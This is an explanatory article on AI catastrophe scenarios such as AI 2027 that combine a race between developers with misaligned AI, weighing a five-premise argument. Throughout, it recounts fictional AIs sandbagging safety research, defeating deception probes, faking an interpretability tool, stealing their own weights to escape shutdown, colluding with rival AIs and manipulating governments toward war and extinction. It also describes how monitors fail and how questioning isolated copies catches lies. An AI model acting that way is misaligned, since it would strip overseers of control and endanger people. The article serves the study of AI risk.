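# AI catastrophe scenarios that combine a race with misalignment

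## What these scenarios claim, and the terms they use

Between 2023 and 2026, forecasters, researchers and bloggers described in some detail how advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. Many of their accounts share a plot. Several companies or countries compete to build the most capable AI. The front-runner's best system has goals its makers never intended, and some of the staff suspect this but cannot prove it. With a rival close behind, the people in charge decide to carry on. To stay ahead, they keep giving the system more authority, until nobody can take any of it back.

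### Terms

A *scenario* is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future. It is meant to be plausible, but its writers need not think it the most likely outcome. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese competitor, DeepCent, to the extinction of humanity in 2030. The writers call it their best guess, but also one of many possible futures. They later added a note that 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts and that their medians were somewhat later. A scenario can also be a recommendation. The same team gives that label to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story illustrates *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing progress in capabilities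 so that safety work can keep up.

A *framework* sorts AI risks into kinds and describes how they affect one another, without characters or dates. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by cause into misuse (deliberate use of AI to do harm, also called *malicious use*), misalignment, and systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through society without anyone intending the result. They list races among the "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category. A framework like this could be right even if every published scenario had the order of events wrong.

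A *race* is competition in which developers or states believe that finishing first, or not finishing second, matters enough to justify taking more risk. Ordinary commercial rivalry without this belief is not a race. In *AI 2027*, the White House believes it must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. The competitors are *AGI projects*, efforts by a company or state to build AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work.

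The *lead* is how far ahead the front-runner is, usually measured in months of progress. OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent when it faces its crucial decision. By then AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and every week the company makes as much progress in algorithms as would once have taken a year. At that speed, a two-month lead can mean a huge gap in capability but still give the front-runner very little time, and OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause could let China take the lead.

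*Misalignment* means that an AI system has goals or dispositions other than those its developers intended. OpenBrain trains its Agent-4 system mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. The resulting system favours success at tasks and further AI progress, and treats its other instructions as a nuisance. The previous model, Agent-3, is misaligned to a lesser degree. It flatters its users and covers up failures but does not work against the company. In the extreme case, a *rogue AI* is a misaligned system that acts against its operators and that they can no longer correct.

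A *warning sign* is evidence of misalignment, seen before any catastrophe, that is strong enough to worry experts but open to other explanations. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4, and Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research. Noise should make a system worse, so it may be disrupting deliberate sabotage, but the result could also be one of the technology's many oddities. Real systems have also begun to produce possible warning signs. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated how AI agents behaved in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found that the agents had developed a universal cheat, according to a summary posted by Cotra, an AI safety researcher. Experts can disagree about whether such cheating points to bad goals or only to sloppy training.

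*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, without a public release. It matters because most rules and promises concern releases. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government knows nothing about the systems already running the company's research. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that internal deployment has also long worried safety researchers because it speeds up AI research, and humans then struggle to follow what is happening.

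*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. OpenBrain reaches it in December 2027, nine months after its systems overtake the best human programmers.

### Why neither half is enough

A race could end very badly even if every competitor's AI did what its developers intended. The winner might use its system to dominate everyone else, or the loser might start a war to prevent that. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes two countries that each build AI to monitor the other's weapons and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. This catastrophe comes from rivalry and doesn't require an AI with goals of its own, and the remedies are arms control and good engineering. In the scenario described above, by contrast,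 the winner of the race is harmed along with everyone else.

A developer with a misaligned system and no competitors can stop when warning signs appear, study the system and build a different one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team proposes suspending Agent-4, returning to Agent-3 and using it to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and their competitor DeepCent is two months behind. Without DeepCent, their only reason to hesitate would be the weak evidence, which is a reason to run more tests, not to continue at full speed. A developer without rivals might still continue out of impatience or greed, but it would be giving up an option that a racing developer believes it does not have. A capable enough system might also resist a shutdown.

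### The argument in five premises

Set out as an argument, the plot looks like this:

1. Rivals are close to one another and fear losing.
2. A narrow lead makes developers cut safety.
3. The leading system is misaligned, and the signs are inconclusive.
4. Those in charge continue anyway.
5. Rivalry then gives the system power.

Therefore a misaligned system ends up with power that humans cannot take back.

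Earlier writers on AI risk also set out arguments in numbered premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts with the claim that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI that plans in pursuit of objectives and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. The five premises here assume that such systems can be built, and concern how competition affects the choices of the people who build them.

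If the first premise is false, the leader has time to set aside a suspicious system. A company three years ahead, or one whose rivals do not much mind coming second, can do so for six months without losing much.

The conclusion can hold even without the second premise. If nobody yet knows how to give an AI the intended goals, a developer can spend heavily on safety and still get a misaligned system. Cutting safety makes misalignment more likely and harder to find, but a careful developer could face the same decision with the same ambiguous evidence.

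The third premise has two parts, that the system is misaligned and that there is some evidence of this but not overwhelming proof. Overwhelming proof would give even a ruthless leader a selfish reason to stop, since a country that wins the race with an AI it cannot control has not really won. If there were no evidence, the misalignment would go undetected, and the race could not be the reason people ignored a warning because there would be no warning to ignore.

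The fourth premise fails in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario that reuses Agent-4 but gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, but Agent-4 has already escaped through a rival. It had a large part in OpenBrain's cybersecurity and let Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. So a decision to halt breaks the chain only if it comes while the developer still has the only copy.

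Without the fifth premise, the system is misaligned and in use but has no way to cause a catastrophe. Some of the staff in *AI 2027* argue that even if Agent-4 is misaligned, it can do little harm under close monitoring in a secure datacentre. They might be right if it stayed there. But its successor, Agent-5, can offer the government a decisive victory over China, and the committee in charge gives it more autonomy to achieve that.

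Each premise has to hold given the ones before it, so the probability of the full chain is the product of these conditional probabilities. If each of the five is 80%, the product is about 33%. The conclusion doesn't need the second premise, and without it the figure is about 41%. The 80% is illustrative, but the arithmetic explains why someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

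### What the race does

"Racing causes AI catastrophe" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

A race can cause misalignment by making training hasty. In the 2026 scenario, OpenBrain lets its model reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read, because this is more efficient than reasoning in text. One competitor copies the technique at once. The other, Elaris Labs, keeps to text after finding that unreadable reasoning makes bad behaviour harder to catch. It falls behind, and adopts neuralese once its researchers think they can do so safely. Competition clearly pushes developers towards a riskier way of building AI in this scenario. The link between the race and misalignment is weaker in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute Agent-4's misalignment to training that cannot distinguish good behaviour from the appearance of it, and to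 managers who will not give up enough performance for safety. They do not expressly attribute the managers' attitude to competition with China, and OpenBrain might have produced much the same system without rivals.

A race can also hide misalignment that would have arisen anyway, because developers test too little. In the 2026 scenario, a company called NeuroMorph retrains its model after an earlier version knowingly made a software change that led to the deaths of four hospital patients. The new model seems better, but the company cannot rule out that the problem has only become subtler. It uses the model internally anyway, because OpenBrain is extending its lead and there is "no time for paranoia". Extra months of testing would help only if the tests could find the problem. Agent-4 can tell when it is being tested because the tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so a longer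 series of the same tests would presumably have produced the same results.

The remaining possibility is that the race prevents a halt even after people have seen the danger. In *AI 2027*, a joint committee of company and government representatives hears the safety researchers' full case and still votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

A law requiring three months of outside testing would help with thin testing, but it would not give developers a way to train an aligned system or change a vote taken in fear of a rival. An agreement between the rivals to stop together might change the vote. Of the race's three roles, preventing a halt matters most to the plot. The scenario still works if misalignment comes from ignorance alone and the signs stay ambiguous however long the testing lasts, as long as the race keeps people from stopping.

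### Versions before 2023

Competition and misalignment both appear in earlier scenarios. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world that gradually hands its decisions to AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime. Some of these systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Competition is in the background, as states that try to slow down "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", and the final collapse probably comes during a shock such as a conflict between states. However, there is no front-runner, and nobody makes an explicit decision to continue. Two years later, Critch made competition central in his "Production Web" stories. Companies that do not automate their management lose out to those that do, until a network of automated firms runs the economy for its own ends and uses up the resources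 that people need to live. Critch varied which jobs were automated first and how banks and governments reacted, but each version ended the same way. He concluded that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may achieve little while the pressure on all of them remains, and he gave AI companies' race to the bottom on safety as an example. Arguably, though, a firm with well-aligned AI could automate just as fully and trade just as fast without turning against its own shareholders. If so, competition leads to the worst outcomes only when combined with misalignment, as it is in the later scenarios.

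*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) argues that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race forward without pausing before their models could defeat humanity; the standard method, training one model on many tasks with human feedback, is enough to reach that level; and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra's fictional company trains a model that learns to look safe because this earns reward, even when it means deceiving the people who grade it. Once many copies are at work in the world and humans are losing control, seizing control becomes a better strategy than looking safe. If the company catches an early attempt and punishes it, the model probably learns to wait for a better opportunity. Cotra adopted the racing assumption as a starting point for discussion, not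 because she believed it, and she set aside how people would respond to warning signs. A company can be "racing forward" in her sense without a competitor, as long as it never pauses. Many safety researchers hoped that AI companies would slow down on reaching dangerous territory, but she was less optimistic. She expected that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would try to race ahead, and that everyone else would feel at least some pressure to get there first.

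## AI 2027: how a two-month lead leads to takeover

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and then added a more hopeful ending that branches off in October 2027.

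AI 2027 supports some steps of its plot with separate research papers, which the team calls supplements, and others with an argument in a footnote or an appendix. The team does little more than assert two of the five premises: that a narrow lead makes developers cut safety, and that those in charge continue anyway.

The team is also less confident about the later parts of the story. Through the end of 2026, they mostly extrapolate trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research, and they think progress that year could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe. By October, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, a task they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

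### A stolen model and a short lead

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese government pools its companies' research. In February 2027 the government steals Agent-2, a model that can triple OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress. The thieves use an insider's administrator access to copy the weights from 25 servers in under two hours. The US President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little damage. Both countries move military forces into position around Taiwan.

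By August OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%. AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times as fast as it would be with humans alone, and DeepCent's 10 times as fast. DeepCent is two months behind and more likely to fall further behind than to catch up.

OpenBrain's research speed was 10 times the old human pace in June and 25 times in August, so its two-month lead is worth roughly 20 to 50 months of research at the human pace. If OpenBrain stopped, DeepCent would need two to five months to catch up at DeepCent's August speed, and less if it sped up. OpenBrain therefore has about that long to investigate a suspicious system before losing first place.

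Both governments think leading in AI is extremely important. Chinese leaders conclude that small differences in AI now will mean critical gaps in military power later. They approach American diplomats about arms control but make no progress, because the US government would rather widen its lead.

AI 2027 assumes that the rivals are close and fear losing. Their closeness is among the best-documented parts of the scenario. One supplement covers computing power. Another, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), forecasts how well American and Chinese projects can protect their models and how good AI becomes at hacking. The theft depends on those forecasts, and without it DeepCent would presumably be further behind. No supplement covers the fear of losing, and the scenario simply describes what each government comes to believe.

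In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, why only one American company is near the front. Lifland said that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when they started the scenario in early 2024, and that by the time this looked doubtful, the story was hard to change. He now thinks a close race between companies is more likely. That makes the premise stronger, since OpenBrain would then be racing both China and American companies it does not trust.

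The claim that this pressure makes developers cut back on safety has much weaker support. OpenBrain does neglect safety. Of the 200 staff who know about its secret models in January 2027, 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment. When the government requires security clearances in May, some people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or access because they might become whistleblowers. The general attitude is that anyone who doubts the alignment methods has to prove that the doubt is justified.

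It is less clear that the narrow lead causes any of this. In the same document, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that real AI companies in 2025 had between zero and a few dozen researchers working on how to align superhuman systems. OpenBrain's ten fall within that range, so the company seems to have kept its old staffing rather than cut it in response to DeepCent. In its list of takeaways, AI Futures Project states that an international race "will lead to cutting corners on safety". It refers readers to supplements for the takeaways on timelines, AI goals and security, but for this one it only repeats that in the story the United States carries on despite warning signs because China is close behind, which illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

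### The case against Agent-4

The next premise is that the leading system is misaligned and the signs are inconclusive. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) addresses the first half of this premise by setting out six kinds of goal that a system like Agent-3 might acquire. These are the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers intended, a distorted version of either, reward itself, proxies (aims that happened to go along with reward during training, such as gathering knowledge or resources), and a catch-all for any other goals.

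Three of the co-authors estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in the system's behaviour. They disagreed widely about reward, which Kokotajlo put at 50% and Thomas Larsen at 5%, and about the written specification, which Larsen put at 5% and Lifland at 40%. All three put proxies at 50% or more, and Agent-4 ends up with proxy goals.

AI 2027 is not a forecast that alignment will fail. When Filan asked how the team had decided on misalignment, Lifland said it was probably just their median view going in, and that he was generally confused about the chance of alignment going well. The writers also concede that their story would be more optimistic if the AIs that automate research still reasoned mostly in honest, readable English, rather than in neuralese as Agent-3 and Agent-4 do.

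As for the signs, OpenBrain has three main pieces of evidence by September 2027, and each has an innocent reading.

- **The noise test.** Random noise improves Agent-4's work on some alignment tasks but not on most other tasks. That is what one would expect if Agent-4 were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it could, but the result could still be a quirk.
- **The probes.** OpenBrain has trained detectors to recognise the internal activity that goes with plotting or deception, and they keep going off. Agent-4 has to think about deception and AI takeover when it does alignment research, so many of the alarms mean nothing. Some go off during unrelated work, which is harder to explain. Still, the detectors are known for false alarms, and all of these could be false.
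- **The model organisms.** These are models that the safety team has deliberately made misaligned. They stay misaligned throughout OpenBrain's training, and its tests do not reveal it. So the company would probably miss a scheming system if it had one, but this does not establish that it has one.

The safety team collects the evidence in a memo. Pieces of evidence that are each weak can be fairly strong together, particularly when the company's own experiments show that stronger evidence would be hard to get. The team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. By this time Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work and its cybersecurity.

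AI 2027 argues well that the evidence of scheming would be inconclusive, but it takes luck for there to be any evidence. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it "very plausible" that nobody would catch the scheming at all, because Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at coding and AI research and they do not know how much effort or expertise a real company would put into looking. If nobody catches Agent-4, there is no memo and no vote, and the system gains power without anyone having chosen to run the risk. The race would still speed things up, but the scenario would no longer involve people continuing despite warning signs, and a policy of stopping at the first warning would not help.

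### The leak and the vote

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which also reports on Agent-4's abilities in bioweapons and persuasion and says it could automate most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

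The White House already worries about misalignment, jobs and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs down after the company's employees protest.

The safety researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. They warn that if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4, there is a serious chance of an AI takeover.

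Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They say slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and they consider both extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring for Agent-4 while work continues at almost full speed.

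The argument about the treaty is odd because nobody proposes finding out whether China is sincere, even though it wanted arms control talks in August and has now joined the calls for a pause. China might be lying, and neither side has a tested way to check the other's datacentres.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain edits the specification and does a little retraining with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned, and it is more careful from then on.

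The whole ending depends on those in charge continuing anyway, which the team mostly assumes. Kokotajlo writes that the company that trains Agent-3 is busy racing and wants to believe its system is safe, and that its leaders will be satisfied as long as there is no conclusive evidence of misalignment. He gives no argument for this. AI Futures Project adds one reason, that the people who decide would lose a lot of power by slowing down. This is a good reason, but it would apply to some extent even without DeepCent.

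### From Agent-5 to extinction

Agent-4's main task is now to build its successor. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers and their Agent-3 assistants. Agent-4 cannot work out which of its many conflicting drives are its real goals, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about the research, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for them to understand.

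Filan raised the objection to Lifland that alignment should be hard for AIs too. Lifland agreed that the difficulties are probably related. His main answer was that Agent-4 puts far more effort into the problem, which he guessed was at least 1,000 times as much high-quality thought as human researchers would put in. That makes Agent-4 more likely to succeed, though it also has to work in secret. Its failure would not necessarily help anyone, because Agent-5 could then have goals that neither OpenBrain nor Agent-4 intended.

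AI 2027 also argues that Agent-4 would choose not to escape. If it escaped, it would have few chips, and people might notice and unite against it. If it stays inside the company, it has OpenBrain's computers and a good chance of advising the government. AI 2027 acknowledges that this could be wrong, particularly if Agent-4 doubted that it could align a successor.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but always reports that the thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 offers the committee profitable products, untraceable cyberattacks and victory over China, and the committee gives it more autonomy.

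DeepCent is now three months behind OpenBrain. His own experts' argument that the AIs may be misaligned has frightened China's leader, and he offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

The argument against pausing changes from October, when the lead is too short to allow a pause, to November, when the reason is that the lead has grown. If both a short lead and a longer one justify continuing, the lead's narrowness explains less than the five premises suggest. The prize for winning is what matters at this point, and a company a year ahead might reason the same way.

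From December, senior officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress consult Agent-5 directly, often for hours a day. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Each country's build-up then gives the other country's AI real evidence to cite. Both governments open special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and robots, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

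The two AIs have meanwhile made a deal to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a treaty that would replace both of them with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, whose stated purpose is the flourishing of both countries. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat this as a credible way to enforce a treaty. Anyone who can align a superintelligence to a specification can align it to a treaty, and once the new system runs on most of a country's chips, a government that cheats has to overcome the system running much of its own infrastructure. But the AIs that design Consensus-1 are both misaligned, and it inherits their goals. The treaty ends the rivalry between the two countries and removes the last check on the AIs.

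In mid-2030 humans are in the way of further expansion, so Consensus-1 quietly spreads biological weapons through major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill most of the rest.

AI 2027 defends the premise that rivalry gives the system power more fully than it defends the vote. An appendix on persuasion argues that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to trust it and its advice is excellent. This makes the takeover easier to believe, but it also makes rivalry less necessary. AI Futures Project says that Agent-5 uses the race as an excuse for wider deployment, but also that the humans wanted wider deployment anyway. Officials might well hand over their decisions to an adviser that good even without a Chinese rival. The weapons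 and the robot factories are more clearly the product of rivalry.

The writers are much less sure that the AI would kill everyone. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very few of such a system's resources, and it might care about them slightly. The five-premise argument does not depend on extinction. Its conclusion is that humans lose power they cannot take back, and in this story that has happened by the end of 2027.

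### The same committee, voting to slow down

In the slowdown ending, the committee hears the same case but votes 6–4 the other way because of public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. Both are also present in the race ending, and two members changing their votes would reverse either result. So even in a story written to show the danger of racing, a two-month lead does not determine what people do.

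OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share instead of shutting Agent-4 down at once. Half a million copies then have to send each other messages in English, and many have to invent new lies to protect old ones. Weaker AIs read all the messages, and the safety team uses the lies they find to train a lie detector.

The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They isolate versions of Agent-4 saved one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict one another under detailed follow-up questions because they can no longer agree on a story. The researchers learn that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand the inside of an AI, and has hidden this so that it could align the next system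 to itself. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

The evidence was inconclusive partly because nobody had separated the copies and questioned them. OpenBrain could have started doing this in September without a complete halt, although it would have lost speed. Its caution does slow it down. Its next model reasons in readable English but speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. In November the President merges the computing power of rival American companies into OpenBrain to protect its shrinking lead. DeepCent still catches up by December, but OpenBrain's extra computing power slowly puts it ahead again by February 2028.

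This ending also contains the scenario's clearest case of a race making a developer cut safety. DeepCent, which had been behind, suspects that its own system is misaligned but sees no way to slow down without losing more ground. It settles for a quick alignment method that reduces performance only a little, and the method fails.

Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the vote to slow down, but they do not recommend the rest of this ending, which they say makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Lifland told Filan that the team had tried for a while to write a version in which two or three months were not enough to solve alignment but things still went well. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because it needed too much cooperation between governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes their current proposal, which does rely on such cooperation: the United States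 and China would agree to license AI chips and track down the existing ones.

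## How other scenarios combine racing and misalignment

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides to shut Agent-4 down, and Agent-4 does not resist. Kokotajlo now calls this a flaw, in a comment published with the 2026 scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*. He thinks a system that capable would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping from its datacentre. The 2026 scenario, written mainly by Steven Veld, has Agent-4 resist and gives OpenBrain two close American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. It also makes smaller changes, with slightly easier alignment, a somewhat more competent US government, and AIs that are better at manipulating people.

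### A closer race and a decision to stop

At the start of 2027, China's DeepCent is more than six months behind OpenBrain, but it narrows the gap by stealing Agent-2. The American companies need money to keep building datacentres, so they also race to sell their models. Some executives want more time to fix the faults but lose the argument.

While updating hospital software that dispenses medicine, NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check to make the program faster. The program then lets extra doses through under heavy load, and four patients die. Congress responds by requiring AI companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing, and it spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, while Elaris devotes 7% and OpenBrain 3%.

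In this story, competition leads to an accident, which leads to more spending on safety. Veld thinks a close race pushes companies to neglect alignment, but he gave this effect little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3% on alignment in *AI 2027*. He put more weight on early releases, which show the public what AI can do, so people are ready to take the memo about Agent-4 seriously when it leaks in October. One commenter found this naive and guessed that AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people before attitudes shifted that much.

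The White House wants more evidence than the memo contains, so the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The Department of Energy isolates copies of both and gives each model the other's complete memories and output logs. In a week, the models run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it points to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

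Their report concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and that a model with hostile goals could probably prevent further training from changing them. That rules out the light retraining OpenBrain settles for in *AI 2027*, and the President orders the company to shut Agent-4 down.

A close domestic competitor makes each company more reluctant to slow down, but it also means the government loses less by stopping the leader, because the President can switch to Elara-3. *AI 2027* has no close American competitor, so its Oversight Committee has to choose between Agent-4 and a much weaker model.

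### Agent-4 finds other hosts

By then DeepCent has the copy of Agent-4 that Chinese hackers stole with its help. DeepCent's own model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. The two AIs secretly cooperate. Hundreds of thousands of copies of each are spread through DeepCent's work, so neither can easily betray the other. Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because it fears sabotage and partly because Deep-2 is now nearly as good. Before the freeze, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. On November 5 it has them posted on every platform it can reach. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

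The United States threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4. It also offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that let American inspectors into their large datacentres. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because the offer would leave them dependent on America. Agent-4 helps criminal groups hack, and some governments then hire it to fight crime. As tension rises, many put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles.

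In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They had hoped for a wider war, but the American retaliation is limited. So they offer Elara-3 a deal in which humans and Elara-3 keep the Earth and a quarter of space, Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 gets the remaining quarter.

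Elara-3 tells the White House about the secret deal, and the White House accepts it. The other governments hear only about an arms control treaty. For the first few months, the treaty requires countries to switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and the economy suffers badly. The three AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal, and by the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips. The deal holds, and humanity settles its quarter of the galaxies under a US-led world government and permanently loses the rest.

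In this scenario, the people in charge stop, at least in America, but misaligned systems still gain power that humans cannot take back. Theft and other governments' fears lead to this outcome, as the committee's vote did in *AI 2027*. Rivalry also matters more to the handover of power than in *AI 2027*, because many of these governments turn to Agent-4 out of fear of the United States.

The better outcome depends on Elara-3 being aligned, and Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He also argues that more companies means more varied models, which raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is not. If each of three companies had an independent 30% chance of aligning its model, there would be a 66% chance that at least one succeeds and a 97% chance that at least one fails. In practice the chances would not be independent,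 because companies copy one another's methods, as NeuroMorph does when it adopts neuralese.

Veld chose the version in which the deal holds largely because peace was easier to model. He does not claim that the deal would probably hold, and he thought a breakdown followed by world war was also plausible. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises.

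### Sable, and a war that the AI starts

The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, depends much less on politics. In the story, a company called Galvanic has its new model, Sable, work on mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. The main steps appear in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video version of the story.

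Galvanic has trained its models not to escape, using half a dozen tricks that worked on earlier ones. But its new model, Sable, reasons mostly in neuralese, and during the run it develops ways of thinking that Galvanic did not foresee. The trick that should have raised an alarm fails. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it solves some of the problems in a way that will reinforce the thoughts it wants later versions to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, still unproven in the story, but holds back to avoid attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and overwrite a smaller model's weights with weights they chose. Eventually there is a global pandemic.

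Adding a competitor would change little in most of these steps. Galvanic never gets a warning it could ignore. The book's main argument is that the misalignment comes from the training method. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains it, training rewards outward behaviour and gives developers no reliable way to choose a system's inner drives. If that is right, a careful company with no competitors could also build Sable. Competition still matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because they want the world to stop building superhuman AI, and racing companies will find it hard to stop.

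For its video, AI in Context made Sable more like a present-day language model, which reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. The makers wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. The change makes the premise easier to accept, but it also means Galvanic could read Sable's reasoning, so the company would have a better chance of noticing a problem.

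Rivalry between countries plays a large part in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), but mostly as something the AI exploits. A company called OpenEye builds a misaligned system, U3, which escapes the company's control and manipulates the United States and China into a war, a deception made easier by their hostility. U3 then releases engineered biological weapons, and only a small number of people survive. A treaty to slow AI development would help only if it came before U3 escaped.

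### Ten endings, one takeover

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, set out to cover a wider range of futures. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios with two endings each, and a misaligned AI takes over in only one of the ten endings. This proportion is not a probability estimate, because the think tank chose the scenarios partly for their variety, so that policymakers could test a policy against very different futures, according to its *The future of AI*. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control the best systems.

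Two of the five scenarios have plenty of competition but no takeover, because AI never becomes capable enough. In "Plateau", progress slows and talk of an arms race fades. In "Big AI", three American companies are closely matched, but their agents still need human supervision. In its worst ending, the companies can bully governments by threatening to withdraw their services.

"Arms Race" has the rivalry of *AI 2027* without the misalignment. China steals American models, then demands a pause in military AI and threatens to act against Taiwan. The United States refuses because neither side could check that the other was complying. In one ending, China invades, largely automated command systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, and the two countries bomb each other's datacentres until they are close to nuclear war. In the other, China blockades Taiwan and a nuclear standoff forces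 both sides into a truce. No AI pursues its own goals in either ending, so solving alignment would not have prevented the war.

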